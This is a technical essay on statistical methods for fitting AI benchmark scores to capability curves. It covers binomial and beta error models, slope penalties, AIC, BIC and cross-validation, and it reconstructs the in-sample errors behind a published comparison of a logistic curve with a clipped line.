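The binomial distribution treats a score as the number of correct answers to n independent questions. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/n). With 100 questions, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 1 point at 99%. For a single question, the binomial likelihood gives binary cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to the actual result. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026)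 used binary cross-entropy to build a mathematics index from results on individual questions.

For averaged scores, Epoch AI's main index uses a beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is

2σ_b · √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%, estimated separately for each benchmark. The spread has the same shape as the binomial's with n = 1/(4σ_b²). A benchmark with σ_b = 0.1 is thus as noisy as a 25-question test, however many questions it really has.

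The next table shows how much a 9-point shortfall lowers the log-likelihood under each error model, relative to a score that exactly matches the prediction. Each one-unit drop makes the observed score about 2.7 times less likely.

| Error model | Predicted 50%, observed 41% | Predicted 99%, observed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares (normal errors, standard deviation 10 points) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Beta, σ_b = 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
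| Binomial, 100 questions | 1.6 | 15.5 |

The penalty for the miss at 99% is about 11 times the penalty for the miss at 50% under the beta model, and nearly 10 times under the binomial.

The contrast is sharper for a single question. Least squares gives little weight to a model's failure on a question it had a 99% chance of passing, even though the squared error is 0.98, compared with 0.25 for a failure at 50%. A failure's influence on the fit depends on how fast the error falls as the parameters move, and the logistic curve is almost flat at 99%. Narrowing the gap between capability and difficulty reduces the squared error at a rate of 0.02 per unit at 99% and 0.25 per unit at 50%. For cross-entropy, the rates are 0.99 and 0.50. The failure at 99% therefore has about a thirteenth of the influence of the failure at 50% under least squares, and twice the influence under cross-entropy.

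Whether least squares or cross-entropy is better depends on why the model failed. If the answer key was wrong, the failure should have little influence on the fit, but cross-entropy would lower the model's estimated capability or flatten the question's curve to accommodate the failure. If the model has a real weakness, least squares discards useful evidence.

The binomial works poorly for large benchmarks. With MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions, its standard deviation at 50% is only 0.4 points. But scores miss the fitted curve by several points because of factors that adding questions doesn't remove, such as specialized models and different test setups. Under the binomial, a 5-point miss on MMLU is nearly 13 standard deviations, so avoiding it would distort other estimates in the fit. The beta model allows a larger σ_b for MMLU instead.

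The beta distribution can't produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting the beta model. The choice of cutoff has some influence on the fit because the beta likelihood depends on the log-odds of the score, which are 6.9 at 99.9% and 9.2 at 99.99%.

Ho and colleagues tested whether their errors were normally distributed. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant departure from normality (p ≈ 0.81), but the Shapiro–Wilk, Anderson–Darling and Jarque–Bera tests all found one. Those three are generally more sensitive to the tails, so large errors may be more common than least squares assumes.

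None of these error models accounts for how Epoch AI chooses scores. When a model has several results on a benchmark, for instance at different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI keeps the highest, which gives models with more runs a small advantage. If three runs have the same expected score and a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will average 1.7 points above that expected score.

### Too little information in the scores

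If every model scores near zero on a benchmark, the scores can't pin down its difficulty. Suppose the best model tested has a capability of 2 on Ho and colleagues' scale and scores 1%. A slope of 1 puts the difficulty at 6.6, while a slope of 3 puts it at 3.5. For a weaker model with a capability of 1, the two curves predict scores of 0.4% and 0.05%, which can't be reliably distinguished with a few hundred questions. But the two difficulties are 3.1 units apart, which is more than five years of progress at the rate of 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured.

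Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, comes close to this case in their data, since most of its scores are clustered at the low end. Ho and colleagues suspect that the difficulties of the newest benchmarks are overestimated. A penalty on slopes could contribute to this, because a shallower curve has to sit farther to the right to give the same low scores.

The usual signs are a wide error bar and a difficulty estimate that changes a lot when one new score is added. Ho and colleagues set their error bars by finding how far an estimate could move before the loss (the total that the fit minimizes) rose by 5%. If the other parameters stay fixed during this test, the error bars don't account for the trade-off between slope and difficulty and are too narrow.

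Benchmarks on which every model scores near 100% have the same problem in reverse. Extreme scores also give less precise estimates of capability. If errors in the score were equal at 99% and 50%, the uncertainty in capability would be 25 times as large at 99%. Under the binomial and beta models, errors at 99% are only a fifth as large as at 50%, so the uncertainty is about five times as large.

### Flat parts of the clipped line

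The clipped line poses a different problem, because the optimizer gets no gradient on its flat parts, where a small change in any parameter leaves the prediction at exactly 0% or 100%. Ho and colleagues' starting values for the logistic fit set α(C − D) to 0, which would put every prediction at the clipped line's lower corner. From there, raising a capability slightly would raise the model's predicted scores, but raising a difficulty slightly or changing a slope would have no effect.

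The next step depends on how the software calculates gradients. If it nudges each parameter upward, it will at first change only the capabilities. Since most scores are above 0%, the capabilities will rise and move the predictions onto the sloping part of the line, where difficulties and slopes also affect them. If the software treats the corner as flat, no parameter change will appear to improve the predictions.

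Ho and colleagues don't report the starting values for their clipped-line fit. It was about as accurate as the logistic fit, so the optimizer didn't stay stuck overall, but it could still have become stuck on individual benchmarks. If one step raises a benchmark's estimated difficulty so far that the line predicts 0% for every model tested, no small change in its difficulty or slope will improve the predictions, even if the models scored 30%. Rerunning a stuck fit from different starting values often gives different estimates.

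The logistic curve has a milder form of the problem because it is never completely flat. Five units from the midpoint (with α = 1), its gradient is about 1/38 of its value at the midpoint. A badly placed benchmark may therefore move so slowly that the optimizer stops too soon.

### Distorted slopes

If the fitted curve has no guessing floor, its slope depends on which models took the test. Suppose scores on a four-option benchmark follow a logistic curve that rises from a floor of 25%, with a slope of 1 and D = 0. Models with capabilities of −4, −2, 0 and 2 would score 26%, 34%, 62.5% and 91%. A logistic curve without a floor has a slope of 0.18 when fitted to the first two scores, 0.59 when fitted to the middle two, and 0.90 when fitted to the last two. When it is fitted to all four, the weakest models tend to score above the curve, and the curve can predict scores below chance.

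Penalties distort slopes too. A penalty on squared slopes pulls them toward zero, and it does so most strongly for benchmarks with few scores. Imagine a benchmark with a true slope of 3 and five models at gaps of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from its difficulty, with no noise in their scores. Minimizing the squared error plus 0.1 times the squared slope gives a slope of about 1.1. With ten models at each gap instead of one, the result is about 2.2. Two benchmarks with identical questions could thus have quite different estimated slopes because more models took one of them. (A regularization error also affected METR's time-horizon estimates.)

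For its mathematics index, Epoch AI set penalties of 0.378 for slopes and 0.0001 for difficulties. It chose these values so that 95% of the questions' slopes would fall within a factor of ten of the median. It left the difficulties, which can reasonably vary a lot, almost unpenalized.

### Practical remedies

Epoch AI fixes the floor in advance by rescaling multiple-choice scores so that random guessing becomes 0. When a known share of a benchmark's questions are faulty, it also rescales scores so that the highest achievable score becomes 100%. For example, the first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, leaving a maximum of 57%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 70%.

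Rescaling can make a model's score negative if its guesses are unlucky. For an index based on WeirdML, Epoch AI set such scores to zero. This introduces a small upward bias, because lucky results stay positive while unlucky ones become zero. Including the floor in the curve instead of rescaling the scores avoids this bias.

Each model and benchmark also needs enough scores away from the ends of the scale. For its separate indices of mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the domain. Applying such a rule to whole models is safer than applying it to individual scores. If every score above 95% were dropped, a model with an expected score of 94% would lose its lucky results and keep its unlucky ones. Ho and colleagues dropped individual scores outside 5% to 95% in simulations that tested whether their method could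 detect faster progress. Their real data included extreme scores, so the simulations left out a difficult part of the problem.

*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off that benchmark designers face. Questions of similar difficulty make a benchmark very sensitive over a narrow range of capability, while questions of varied difficulty cover a wide range with more noise at each level. Adding questions improves sensitivity throughout the range.

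When each run takes seconds, it is practical to repeat the fit from several starting points. If the runs end with different losses, some of them stopped short of the best fit. If the losses are equal but the parameters differ even after conversion to the same scale, the data can't determine those parameters. A finished logistic fit provides a good starting point for fitting a clipped line. The tangent to the logistic curve at its midpoint has slope α/4 and crosses 0% at D − 2/α, where α is the logistic slope and D is the difficulty. The logistic curve for OTIS Mock AIME calculated earlier, with D = 141.5 and α = 0.224, becomes a line that leaves 0% at 132.6 and reaches 100% at 150.4.

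Priors, which state what values are plausible before the fit, can replace a penalty toward zero. Epoch AI uses a lognormal prior for slopes, which keeps them positive and pulls them toward a typical value of 1 on the fitting scale. The fit also estimates how widely slopes vary. At the middle of the prior for that variation, 95% of slopes lie within a factor of 2.7 of the typical one. The prior for difficulty is flat between −50 and 50, but the slope prior still helps constrain the difficulty of benchmarks that have only low scores, because an extremely high difficulty would require an unusually shallow slope.

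Epoch's Bayesian fit draws thousands of plausible parameter sets instead of finding a single best one. Capability, difficulty and slope are so strongly correlated that the standard method needs about 12,000 draws in each of four independent runs. Epoch uses a short pilot to estimate the correlations, which cuts the main fit to 1,000 draws per run. It then checks that the four runs agree closely and that every parameter has the equivalent of at least 400 independent draws. If a fit fails either check, Epoch repeats it with more draws.

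## Measures for choosing between curves

An analyst can compare two fitted curves by how closely they match the scores used for fitting or by how well they predict held-out scores. The first comparison is easy but favors curves with more parameters, because extra parameters reduce in-sample error even when they describe only noise. AIC and BIC compensate by penalizing the number of parameters, while cross-validation measures held-out error directly.

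### Mean squared error and R²

If y is an observed score, ŷ the curve's prediction, ȳ the mean of the observed scores and n their number, then

- Residual sum of squares: RSS = Σ(y − ŷ)²
- Mean squared error: MSE = RSS/n
- R² = 1 − RSS/Σ(y − ȳ)²

The square root of the MSE is a typical miss in percentage points. R² compares the curve with a flat prediction at the mean score. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a curve that does only as well as the mean, and it can be negative on held-out data. R² depends on how spread out the scores are. A typical miss of 5 points gives an R² of 0.96 if the scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, but 0.75 if the standard deviation is 10 points. R² can therefore rank two curves on the same scores, but it is a poor way to compare fit across benchmarks.

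Take eight invented models with known capabilities, whose true expected scores rise in a straight line:

| Capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True expected score | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| Observed score | 18% | 20% | 38% | 47% | 50% | 66% | 80% | 81% |

Fitted by least squares, a straight line (two coefficients) has a mean squared error (MSE) of 14.1 squared percentage points, and a cubic (four coefficients) has an MSE of 12.2. The cubic's MSE can't be higher than the line's on the data used to fit them, because every straight line is a cubic with two coefficients set to zero.

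On fresh scores from the same eight models, the cubic's expected MSE is 1.95 higher than the line's, exactly the amount by which it was lower in sample. The cubic's two extra coefficients fitted only noise, which moved its fitted values farther from the true expected scores, and the fresh scores have different noise.

Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, traced the problem to using the data twice, once to fit the curve and once to check it. Turney, in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Error*, analyzed the extreme case of a curve that passes through every observed score. Such a curve has no in-sample error, but its expected squared error on fresh scores is twice the lowest achievable. This result assumes the fresh scores come from the same positions on the horizontal axis. The error could be larger for a new model with a different capability.

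### AIC and BIC

For a least-squares curve that is linear in its p coefficients, the MSE on fresh scores exceeds the in-sample MSE by 2pσ²/n on average, where σ² is the noise variance. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) extends this kind of correction to other curves fitted by maximum likelihood.

Akaike (1973), in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, connected likelihood with information theory. On this view the best curve is the one that loses the least information about how the data arise, which is also the one with the highest expected log-likelihood on new data. The in-sample log-likelihood overestimates that quantity by about k, the number of fitted parameters. Subtracting k and multiplying by −2 gives the AIC. The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, has a different penalty:

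- AIC = −2 ln L + 2k
- BIC = −2 ln L + k·ln n

L is the maximized likelihood. If the errors are normally distributed with equal variance, these become, apart from a constant shared by all the curves,

- AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k
- BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

Lower is better for both. In the least-squares versions k must include the error variance, as Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, point out, so the line has k = 3 and the cubic k = 5. They also give a version for small samples:

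AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc, the version of AIC corrected for small samples, unless there are more than about 40 data points per parameter for the candidate curve with the most parameters. Benchmark fits usually have far fewer. Ho and colleagues, for example, had about five scores per free parameter.

| Measure | Line | Cubic |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample MSE | 14.1 | 12.2 |
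| R² | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| AIC | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| AICc | 33.2 | 60.0 |
| BIC | 27.4 | 30.4 |

Only differences between AIC values are meaningful. Burnham and Anderson's rules of thumb are that a curve within 2 of the lowest AIC has substantial support, one 4 to 7 above it has considerably less, and one more than 10 above it has essentially none. The strength of evidence, as a ratio, is e^(Δ/2), where Δ is the difference, so the AIC difference of 2.8 favors the line by about 4 to 1. The cubic has essentially no support under AICc, the appropriate version for eight scores.

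Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, derived BIC by assigning each candidate model a prior probability and looking for the one that is most probable given the data. In large samples the choice of priors stops mattering, which leaves the BIC formula. Schwarz proved this for independent, identically distributed observations and for linear models within a standard family of distributions. Logistic curves with estimated capabilities don't meet those conditions, so applying BIC to them relies on later extensions or on assuming without proof that the result still holds.

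The usual derivation of AIC assumes independent errors, a large sample, and a curve close enough to the truth for the overestimate to be about k. It also uses derivatives that don't exist at the clipped line's corners. Penalties and priors constrain the parameters, so the number of parameters overstates how flexible the curve is.

BIC penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC once there are eight or more observations, because ln n then exceeds 2. With 1,324 scores, ln n is 7.2. If an analyst added a fitted ceiling to each of Ho and colleagues' 38 benchmarks, the 38 extra parameters would have to cut the RSS by more than 5.6% to lower the AIC. The threshold would be 8.7% for AICc and 18.6% for BIC, so a 12% cut would justify adding the ceilings under AICc but not under BIC.

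Whether AICc or BIC predicts better depends on what the simpler curve leaves out. Burnham and Anderson simulated data sets of body measurements for 252 men and used up to 13 of the measurements to predict a quantity derived from body density. When only one measurement mattered, choosing by AICc gave 2.5 times the squared prediction error of choosing by BIC. When all 13 mattered, most of them only a little, AICc gave about a quarter less error than BIC. A guessing floor on a four-option benchmark resembles the first case because it is a single large effect that is either present or absent. The exact shape of a benchmark's curve near 0% and 100% is more like the second case because it depends on many small differences among questions. No candidate curve is likely to match that shape exactly, which favors AICc.

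*An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection* (Shao, 1997) draws a similar distinction for linear models. AIC suits problems in which no candidate of fixed size is correct, and BIC suits those in which at least one is. In a simulation with 40 observations and five possible terms, two of which mattered, AIC selected the right combination 57% of the time and a criterion close to BIC selected it 80% of the time. When all five terms mattered, both selected all five every time.

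One of Shao's examples resembles the benchmark problem, where each new AI model adds a few scores and one more parameter. In the example, the data come from many groups with a few observations in each, and the choice is between one common average and a separate average for every group. As the number of groups grows, a penalty that increases with n, like BIC's, eventually leads to choosing the common average even if the groups differ. A constant penalty of 2 per parameter avoids this flaw, provided the noise level is well estimated.

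### Curves with equal parameter counts

On the same scores, the logistic curve and the clipped line have the same n and the same k. The penalties 2k and k·ln n are therefore identical for both curves and cancel in the comparison, as does the extra term in AICc. For curves A and B, all three differences reduce to

AIC_A − AIC_B = BIC_A − BIC_B = n·ln(RSS_A/RSS_B)

If two curves have the same number of parameters, the one with the lower RSS also has the better AIC, AICc, BIC, in-sample MSE and R². Agreement among these measures is therefore not additional evidence. One two-parameter family may still fit noise more easily than another, and neither AIC nor BIC accounts for that.

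The size of the difference can also mislead. With 1,324 scores, an RSS 1% lower gives a difference of 13.3, which by the rules of thumb leaves the other curve with essentially no support. But the formula assumes that all 1,324 scores are independent. If they carry only as much information as 200 independent scores, because the models and benchmarks are related, the same 1% gives a difference of 2.

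### Cross-validation step by step

K-fold cross-validation divides the data into K parts, called folds. With K = 10 and a table of benchmark scores, the steps are:

1. Shuffle the scores and deal them into ten folds of roughly equal size.
2. Set the first fold aside. Fit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the other nine, along with anything else the data determine, such as a fitted floor or the strength of a penalty.
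3. Predict the scores in the first fold and record the errors.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds, starting the fit afresh each time.
5. Average the squared errors. Each score has now contributed one error, from a fit that did not use it.
6. Do the same for the other curve with the same folds.

Leave-one-out cross-validation treats each score as a separate fold. On the eight invented scores, the leave-one-out MSE is 26.7 for the line and 69.0 for the cubic. More than half of the cubic's total squared error comes from the weakest and strongest models. When either is left out, the cubic has to extrapolate, and it misses the strongest model's score by 15 points.

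Cross-validation evaluates a fitting method rather than one particular fitted curve. Plutowski, Sakata and White showed in *Cross-Validation Estimates IMSE* that two common versions give unbiased estimates of the mean squared error averaged over all possible training sets of a given size. Because that size is slightly smaller than the full data set, the estimated error is a little too high. With ten or more folds, this bias is typically small compared with the random variation in the estimate.

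*An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion* (Stone, 1977) proves that leave-one-out cross-validation with a logarithmic score leads to the same choices as AIC in large samples. The proof's key assumption is that the fitted family contains the true model. If it doesn't, the two methods can lead to different choices, and cross-validation has the advantage of not needing a parameter count.

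Like AIC, leave-one-out cross-validation tends to keep unnecessary parameters. Shao's earlier paper, *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation*, showed that its chance of selecting the best-predicting linear model doesn't approach 100% as the data grow. Holding out much more of the data fixes this. Under Shao's 1997 formula, leaving out d of n observations acts like a penalty of n/(n − d) + 1 per parameter, so leaving out a tenth of the data corresponds to a penalty of 2.1 and leaving out half corresponds to 3. In the simulation where only two of the five terms mattered, leaving out one observation at a time found the right combination 48% of the time, and leaving out 25 of the 40 found it 93% of the time. When all five terms mattered, leaving out 25 missed the full combination in 5% of runs, because the remaining 15 observations were sometimes too few to show that every term was needed.

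### What to hold out

Cross-validation that holds out individual scores at random tests whether a curve can fill gaps in a table of scores. A curve can do this well but forecast the scores of future models poorly, or the reverse.

| Held out | Forecasting question | What the prediction still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores | What would a known model score on an existing benchmark it hasn't taken? | Other scores for that model and that benchmark |
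| Whole models | How will a new model do on existing benchmarks? | A few of its scores, or a stand-in such as training compute |
| Whole benchmarks | How will existing models do on a new benchmark? | Scores from a few models, to set its difficulty and slope |
| Families of similar tasks | Does the curve hold for an unfamiliar kind of task? | A measure of the new tasks' difficulty, such as the time people need |
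| Everything after a date | How will future models score? | A forecast of capability, or a curve in release date or compute |

The third column matters because a model with no scores has no estimated capability. An analyst who holds out whole models must reveal a few scores for each model, estimate its capability with the benchmarks' parameters fixed, and predict the rest. Results depend on which scores the analyst reveals, because extreme scores provide little information about capability.

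The last row is a backtest, which fits the curve to models released before a cutoff date and predicts the scores of later ones. Random folds leave later and stronger models in the training data, so the curve only has to interpolate. In a backtest, the training scores on a benchmark may all be 30% or lower when the curve must predict 80%, so curves with the same middle but different tails give different predictions. A single cutoff yields few independent tests because one surprising year affects every later score. Using several cutoffs helps, though their results overlap.

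Cross-validation can favor an overfitted curve when related data are split across folds. Suppose each model appears twice, at two settings with the same capability. The two scores share an error with a standard deviation of 5 points because of how the developer trained the model, and each also has its own error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If one score is in the training data, a curve that memorizes every score predicts the other with an expected squared error of 2, compared with 26 for the true curve. Cross-validation would therefore select the memorizing curve. On an unrelated model of the same capability, however, that curve's expected squared error is 52, while the true curve's is still 26. Putting both settings in the same fold removes the problem. Models from one family, benchmarks that share questions, and variants of one task also need to be grouped this way.

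Held-out data can also leak, less obviously, through the capability estimates on the horizontal axis. If an analyst uses published capability estimates to cross-validate a curve for GPQA Diamond, those estimates already reflect the held-out GPQA scores. The same problem occurs in a backtest that uses today's capability values for models released in 2024, because later results have changed the difficulty estimates used to compute those values. In both cases, the analyst has to re-estimate capability within each fold, using only the training data.

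### Expected log predictive density

Squared error judges only the center of a prediction. A Bayesian fit gives a whole distribution for each score, and its usual measure is the expected log predictive density (elpd), the log of the density that the fit assigns to new data, averaged over what those data might be and summed over the n scores. Leave-one-out estimates it as

elpd_loo = Σ ln p(y_i | y_−i)

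where y_−i means all the scores except y_i. Higher is better. Suppose two fits predict 60% for a model, one with a standard deviation of 5 points and the other with 10. If the score is 62%, the narrower prediction comes out ahead by 0.6. If the score is 70%, it loses by 0.8. The MSE can't tell the two fits apart.

Refitting a Bayesian model once for each left-out score would be slow. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, avoid this by reweighting the parameter sets drawn in a single fit. To approximate leaving out a score, they weight each parameter set by 1/p, where p is the density that set gives the score, so sets that match the score closely count for less. Because a few sets can get very large weights, the method smooths the largest 20% of the weights and reports a number for how heavy their tail is.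 If that number is above 0.7, Vehtari and colleagues advise refitting without the score, or using K-fold cross-validation if many scores fail the check. In benchmark data, the scores likely to fail are those that strongly influence the fit, such as the only result well above zero on a new benchmark.

Leaving out one score at a time has the leakage problem described above, and for related data it may be better to leave out a group and score it jointly. For example, on two near-duplicate mathematics benchmarks, a model that beats its prediction by 10 points on both is unremarkable, while one that beats it by 10 on the first and falls short by 10 on the second is very strange. Scoring the benchmarks one at a time makes the two cases look equally surprising. *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (Cooper, Simpson and colleagues, 2023) compared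 the approaches on simulated time series. As successive observations became more dependent, scoring them one at a time led to the wrong model more often, while joint scoring was barely affected. Joint scoring requires a fit that models the correlation between errors.

### Uncertainty in the difference

Two curves tend to predict the same unusual scores poorly, so comparing separate error bars for each curve wastes information. It is better to compare the curves score by score. If d_i is the difference in log predictive density for score i, the estimated difference in expected log predictive density (elpd) is the sum of the d_i, and its standard error is √n times their standard deviation, where n is the number of scores.

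The method also works for squared errors. For the eight invented scores, the cubic's leave-one-out squared error is on average 42.3 higher than the line's, with a standard error of 24.9. A normal approximation gives a 96% chance that the line predicts better. But 60% of the total difference comes from the strongest model, and eight scores are too few for the approximation to be reliable.

Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, found that this standard error is often too small. The d_i are not independent, because any two of the fits used to compute them share nearly all their data, and there is in general no unbiased estimate of the variance. They found the standard error unreliable in three situations: when there are few observations, when there are outliers that neither model accounts for, and when the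 models make similar predictions. The last applies to most comparisons between S-shaped curves, which nearly coincide in the middle of the range.

If errors are related within a model, an analyst can add up the differences for each model and treat the totals as the observations. Ho and colleagues' data would then have 179 observations instead of 1,324. Grouping by benchmark would leave 38. Trying both groupings is useful because a curve's advantage may come from two or three benchmarks.

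### Choosing a measure by purpose

1. Start from the prediction that the curve will have to make, and hold out data in the same pattern. For missing scores, use random folds with related entries kept together. For future models, use a backtest.
2. Use squared error if only the predicted score matters. Use log predictive density if the forecast will carry a range, or if the outcomes are successes and failures on single tasks.
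3. If refitting is impractical and the curves differ in their number of parameters, use AICc for prediction. BIC is more suitable for asking whether a distinct feature, such as a guessing floor, is present at all. If the parameter counts are equal, report the RSS and leave out the criteria.
4. Compute the paired difference with its standard error, grouped by model and by benchmark. If it is less than about two standard errors, treat the curves as tied. For forecasts, averaging the tied curves is often better than picking one. In Burnham and Anderson's simulations, averaging with AICc weights cut squared prediction error by 13% to 27% compared with using the best model alone.
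5. If the purpose is to estimate capability, also compare the capabilities that each curve implies, since two curves can tie on every measure here and still disagree about how far apart the best models are.

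## Logistic curve against clipped line on 1,324 benchmark scores

Ho and colleagues tested their choice of link function in a short appendix. They refitted their equation with a clipped line in place of the logistic curve, following David Owen's 2024 work on predicting benchmark scores, and ran 10-fold cross-validation on both. They printed these results:

| Curve | R² | MSE | AIC | BIC | Parameters |
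|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.8641 | 0.0098 | −6490.4 | −5177.7 | 253 |
| Clipped line | 0.8683 | 0.0095 | −6472.1 | −5159.5 | 253 |

The scores run from 0 to 1, so an MSE of 0.01 means a typical error of 10 percentage points. Ho and colleagues conclude that the logistic curve and the clipped line do similarly well in cross-validation, and they use the logistic for their main results.

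The R² and MSE columns favor the clipped line, while the AIC and BIC columns favor the logistic curve. Both curves use the same scores and the same number of parameters, so all four measures would rank them the same way if they came from the same set of errors. They must therefore come from two different sets.

### Recovering the in-sample error

The table's caption mentions both model fits and cross-validation but doesn't say which columns belong to which. The numbers themselves give a good indication.

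The AIC and BIC values describe fits to all 1,324 scores. BIC exceeds AIC by k(ln n − 2), where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of scores. The difference is 1312.67 for both curves, which gives n = 1,324 with k = 253. A fit to nine-tenths of the scores, as in one round of cross-validation, would have given a difference of about 1,286.

The least-squares formula AIC = n·ln(MSE) + 2k then gives the in-sample error. For the logistic curve, ln(MSE) = (−6490.4 − 506)/1324 = −5.284, which makes the MSE 0.00507. The same calculation gives 0.00514 for the clipped line. If the printed MSEs were in-sample errors, the clipped line would have had the lower AIC, about −5659 compared with −5618 for the logistic curve.

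| Measure | Logistic | Clipped line |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample MSE (reconstructed) | 0.00507 | 0.00514 |
| Typical in-sample miss | 7.1 points | 7.2 points |
| MSE as printed, apparently held-out | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |
| Typical held-out miss | 9.9 points | 9.7 points |

The R² column is consistent with the printed MSEs. Dividing each MSE by 1 − R² should give the variance of the scores, and it gives 0.072 for both curves. With the reconstructed errors, the two variances would differ by about 5%, even though both curves are fitted to the same scores. If the variance is 0.072, the in-sample R² is about 0.93 for both curves.

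A held-out error nearly twice the in-sample error is also plausible. A standard approximation divides the in-sample MSE by (1 − k/n)², which gives 0.0077 for the logistic curve. The printed 0.0098 is higher, but the approximation assumes that every score has about the same influence on the fit. Some models have only four scores, and leaving one out can move their estimated capability a lot.

Some software adds a constant to the AIC that the formula above omits. If the AIC here includes it, the typical in-sample miss would be only 1.7 points, too small for a fit with visible outliers on several benchmarks. The ratio of the two in-sample errors would be the same either way.

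These results are reconstructed from the printed figures and have not been checked against the code that Ho and colleagues released. If the reconstruction is right, the logistic curve matches the scores used for fitting slightly better, and the clipped line predicts held-out scores slightly better.

### An AIC difference of 18

The logistic curve's AIC is 18.2 lower than the clipped line's, an evidence ratio of about 9,000 to 1. By the usual rules of thumb, this leaves the clipped line with essentially no support. But the residual sums of squares differ only slightly, at 6.71 for the logistic curve and 6.81 for the clipped line. A single score that the logistic curve matched exactly and the clipped line missed by 30 points would account for that difference.

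The ratio assumes 1,324 independent errors. If the scores instead came in groups of five related models on the same benchmark, with a correlation of 0.5 between errors within a group, the data would carry about as much information as 440 independent scores. The AIC difference would then shrink to 6, a ratio of about 20 to 1. If errors within each group were perfectly correlated, the difference would be less than 4. Such clustering would greatly weaken the evidence for the logistic curve but not reverse it.

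A different error model could reverse the result. Least squares assumes that errors are normally distributed with the same variance everywhere, and the paper's normality tests gave mixed results. If scores on one benchmark scatter three times as widely as on another, each score on the noisier benchmark adds nine times as much to the total squared error on average, so a few noisy benchmarks could determine which curve fits better. Epoch AI's current index reduces their influence by using separate noise levels, but it keeps the logistic curve.

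The clipped line can't directly replace the logistic curve in the index, because the index's beta distribution isn't defined for an expected score of exactly 0% or 100%, which the clipped line predicts for many models. An analyst would have to cut the line off at, say, 0.1% and 99.9%, and the result could depend on the cutoff. The logistic version already has a related problem with observed scores, as *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out.

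The penalty in the fit also complicates the comparison, because AIC assumes that each curve has been fitted as closely as possible. If the penalty, which has a strength of 0.1, applies to the 179 capabilities, and these have a standard deviation of 0.5 around zero, it adds about 4.5 to the total. The two curves' squared errors differ by only 0.09, so small differences in how the penalty affects each curve could produce that gap.

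The penalty may well affect the two fits differently. Fixing WinoGrande's slope at 1 makes its clipped line rise from 0% to 100% over one unit of capability. A logistic curve with slope 1 is a quarter as steep at its midpoint. If both fits used this anchor, capabilities would be about four times closer together on the clipped line's scale, and a penalty on squared capabilities would be about 16 times weaker. The two fits would then differ in flexibility even though each has 253 parameters.

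The optimizer may also have stopped early on the flat parts of the clipped line. This would raise the line's in-sample error, but the increase would not be evidence about the shape of the benchmarks.

### Is the held-out gap noise?

Comparing held-out error doesn't require counting parameters, but the table gives no standard error for the difference of about 0.0003 between the mean squared errors, 0.0098 and 0.0095. A paired test of the score-by-score differences in squared error, using the same folds, would provide one.

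Their spread can be estimated roughly without rerunning anything. If two predictions for a score differ by δ, and the average of their errors is e, then their squared errors differ by 2eδ. The clipped line that best matches a logistic curve with α = 1, over four units of capability on each side of the midpoint, still differs from it by about 3.4 points (root mean square). If the fitted predictions differ by about that much, the results are:

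| Comparison | Favored curve | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample squared error | Logistic | 0.5 |
| Held-out squared error | Clipped line | 1.7 |

If the predictions typically differ by only 2 points, the gaps are 0.9 and 2.8 standard errors. The in-sample advantage, which is 9,000 to 1 by AIC, is then probably well within the noise. The clipped line's held-out advantage is somewhat more convincing, but these figures are calculated as if the scores were independent. If the scores carry only as much information as a third as many independent ones, a gap of 1.7 standard errors shrinks to 1.0.

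A proper test would add up the differences for each model and then randomly flip the signs of the 179 totals, thousands of times. If the flipped totals often add up to a gap as large as the real one, the gap could easily be noise. The same test works for the 38 benchmark totals. Repeating the cross-validation with different random folds would also be useful, because a gap this small could change sign when the folds change.

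Even a clear result would say little about forecasting, because the folds presumably held out individual scores at random rather than later models.

Squared error is also insensitive near 0% and 100%. A logistic prediction of 2% for a model that scored 0% has a squared error of only 0.0004, compared with an average of 0.0098. Reporting the errors separately for scores below 10% and above 90% would show more about the tails than the overall average does.

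### Curve error and dimension error

The typical error on held-out scores is nearly 10 points for both the logistic curve and the clipped line. The two errors differ by about 0.15 points, so most of the error must have causes other than the choice between these two forms.

Dividing the logistic curve's residual sum of squares by n − k, which allows for the fitted parameters, gives an error variance of about 0.0063, or a typical miss of 7.9 points. By this rough estimate, about a third of the held-out MSE comes from estimating 253 numbers from only 1,324 scores. Some of the remaining error comes from chance in which questions a model gets right. On a benchmark with 100 questions, chance alone would produce a typical miss of at most 5 points. The rest comes from differences in test setup, errors in the curve, and describing each model with a single capability number.

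A curve with the wrong shape will tend to overpredict, or underpredict, the scores of all models with similar capability on a given benchmark. Errors from a missing dimension can go in opposite directions for two models with the same capability, because the models have different strengths. If those two models score 70% and 50%, any curve has to predict the same score for both, and the best prediction, 60%, is off by 10 points for each.

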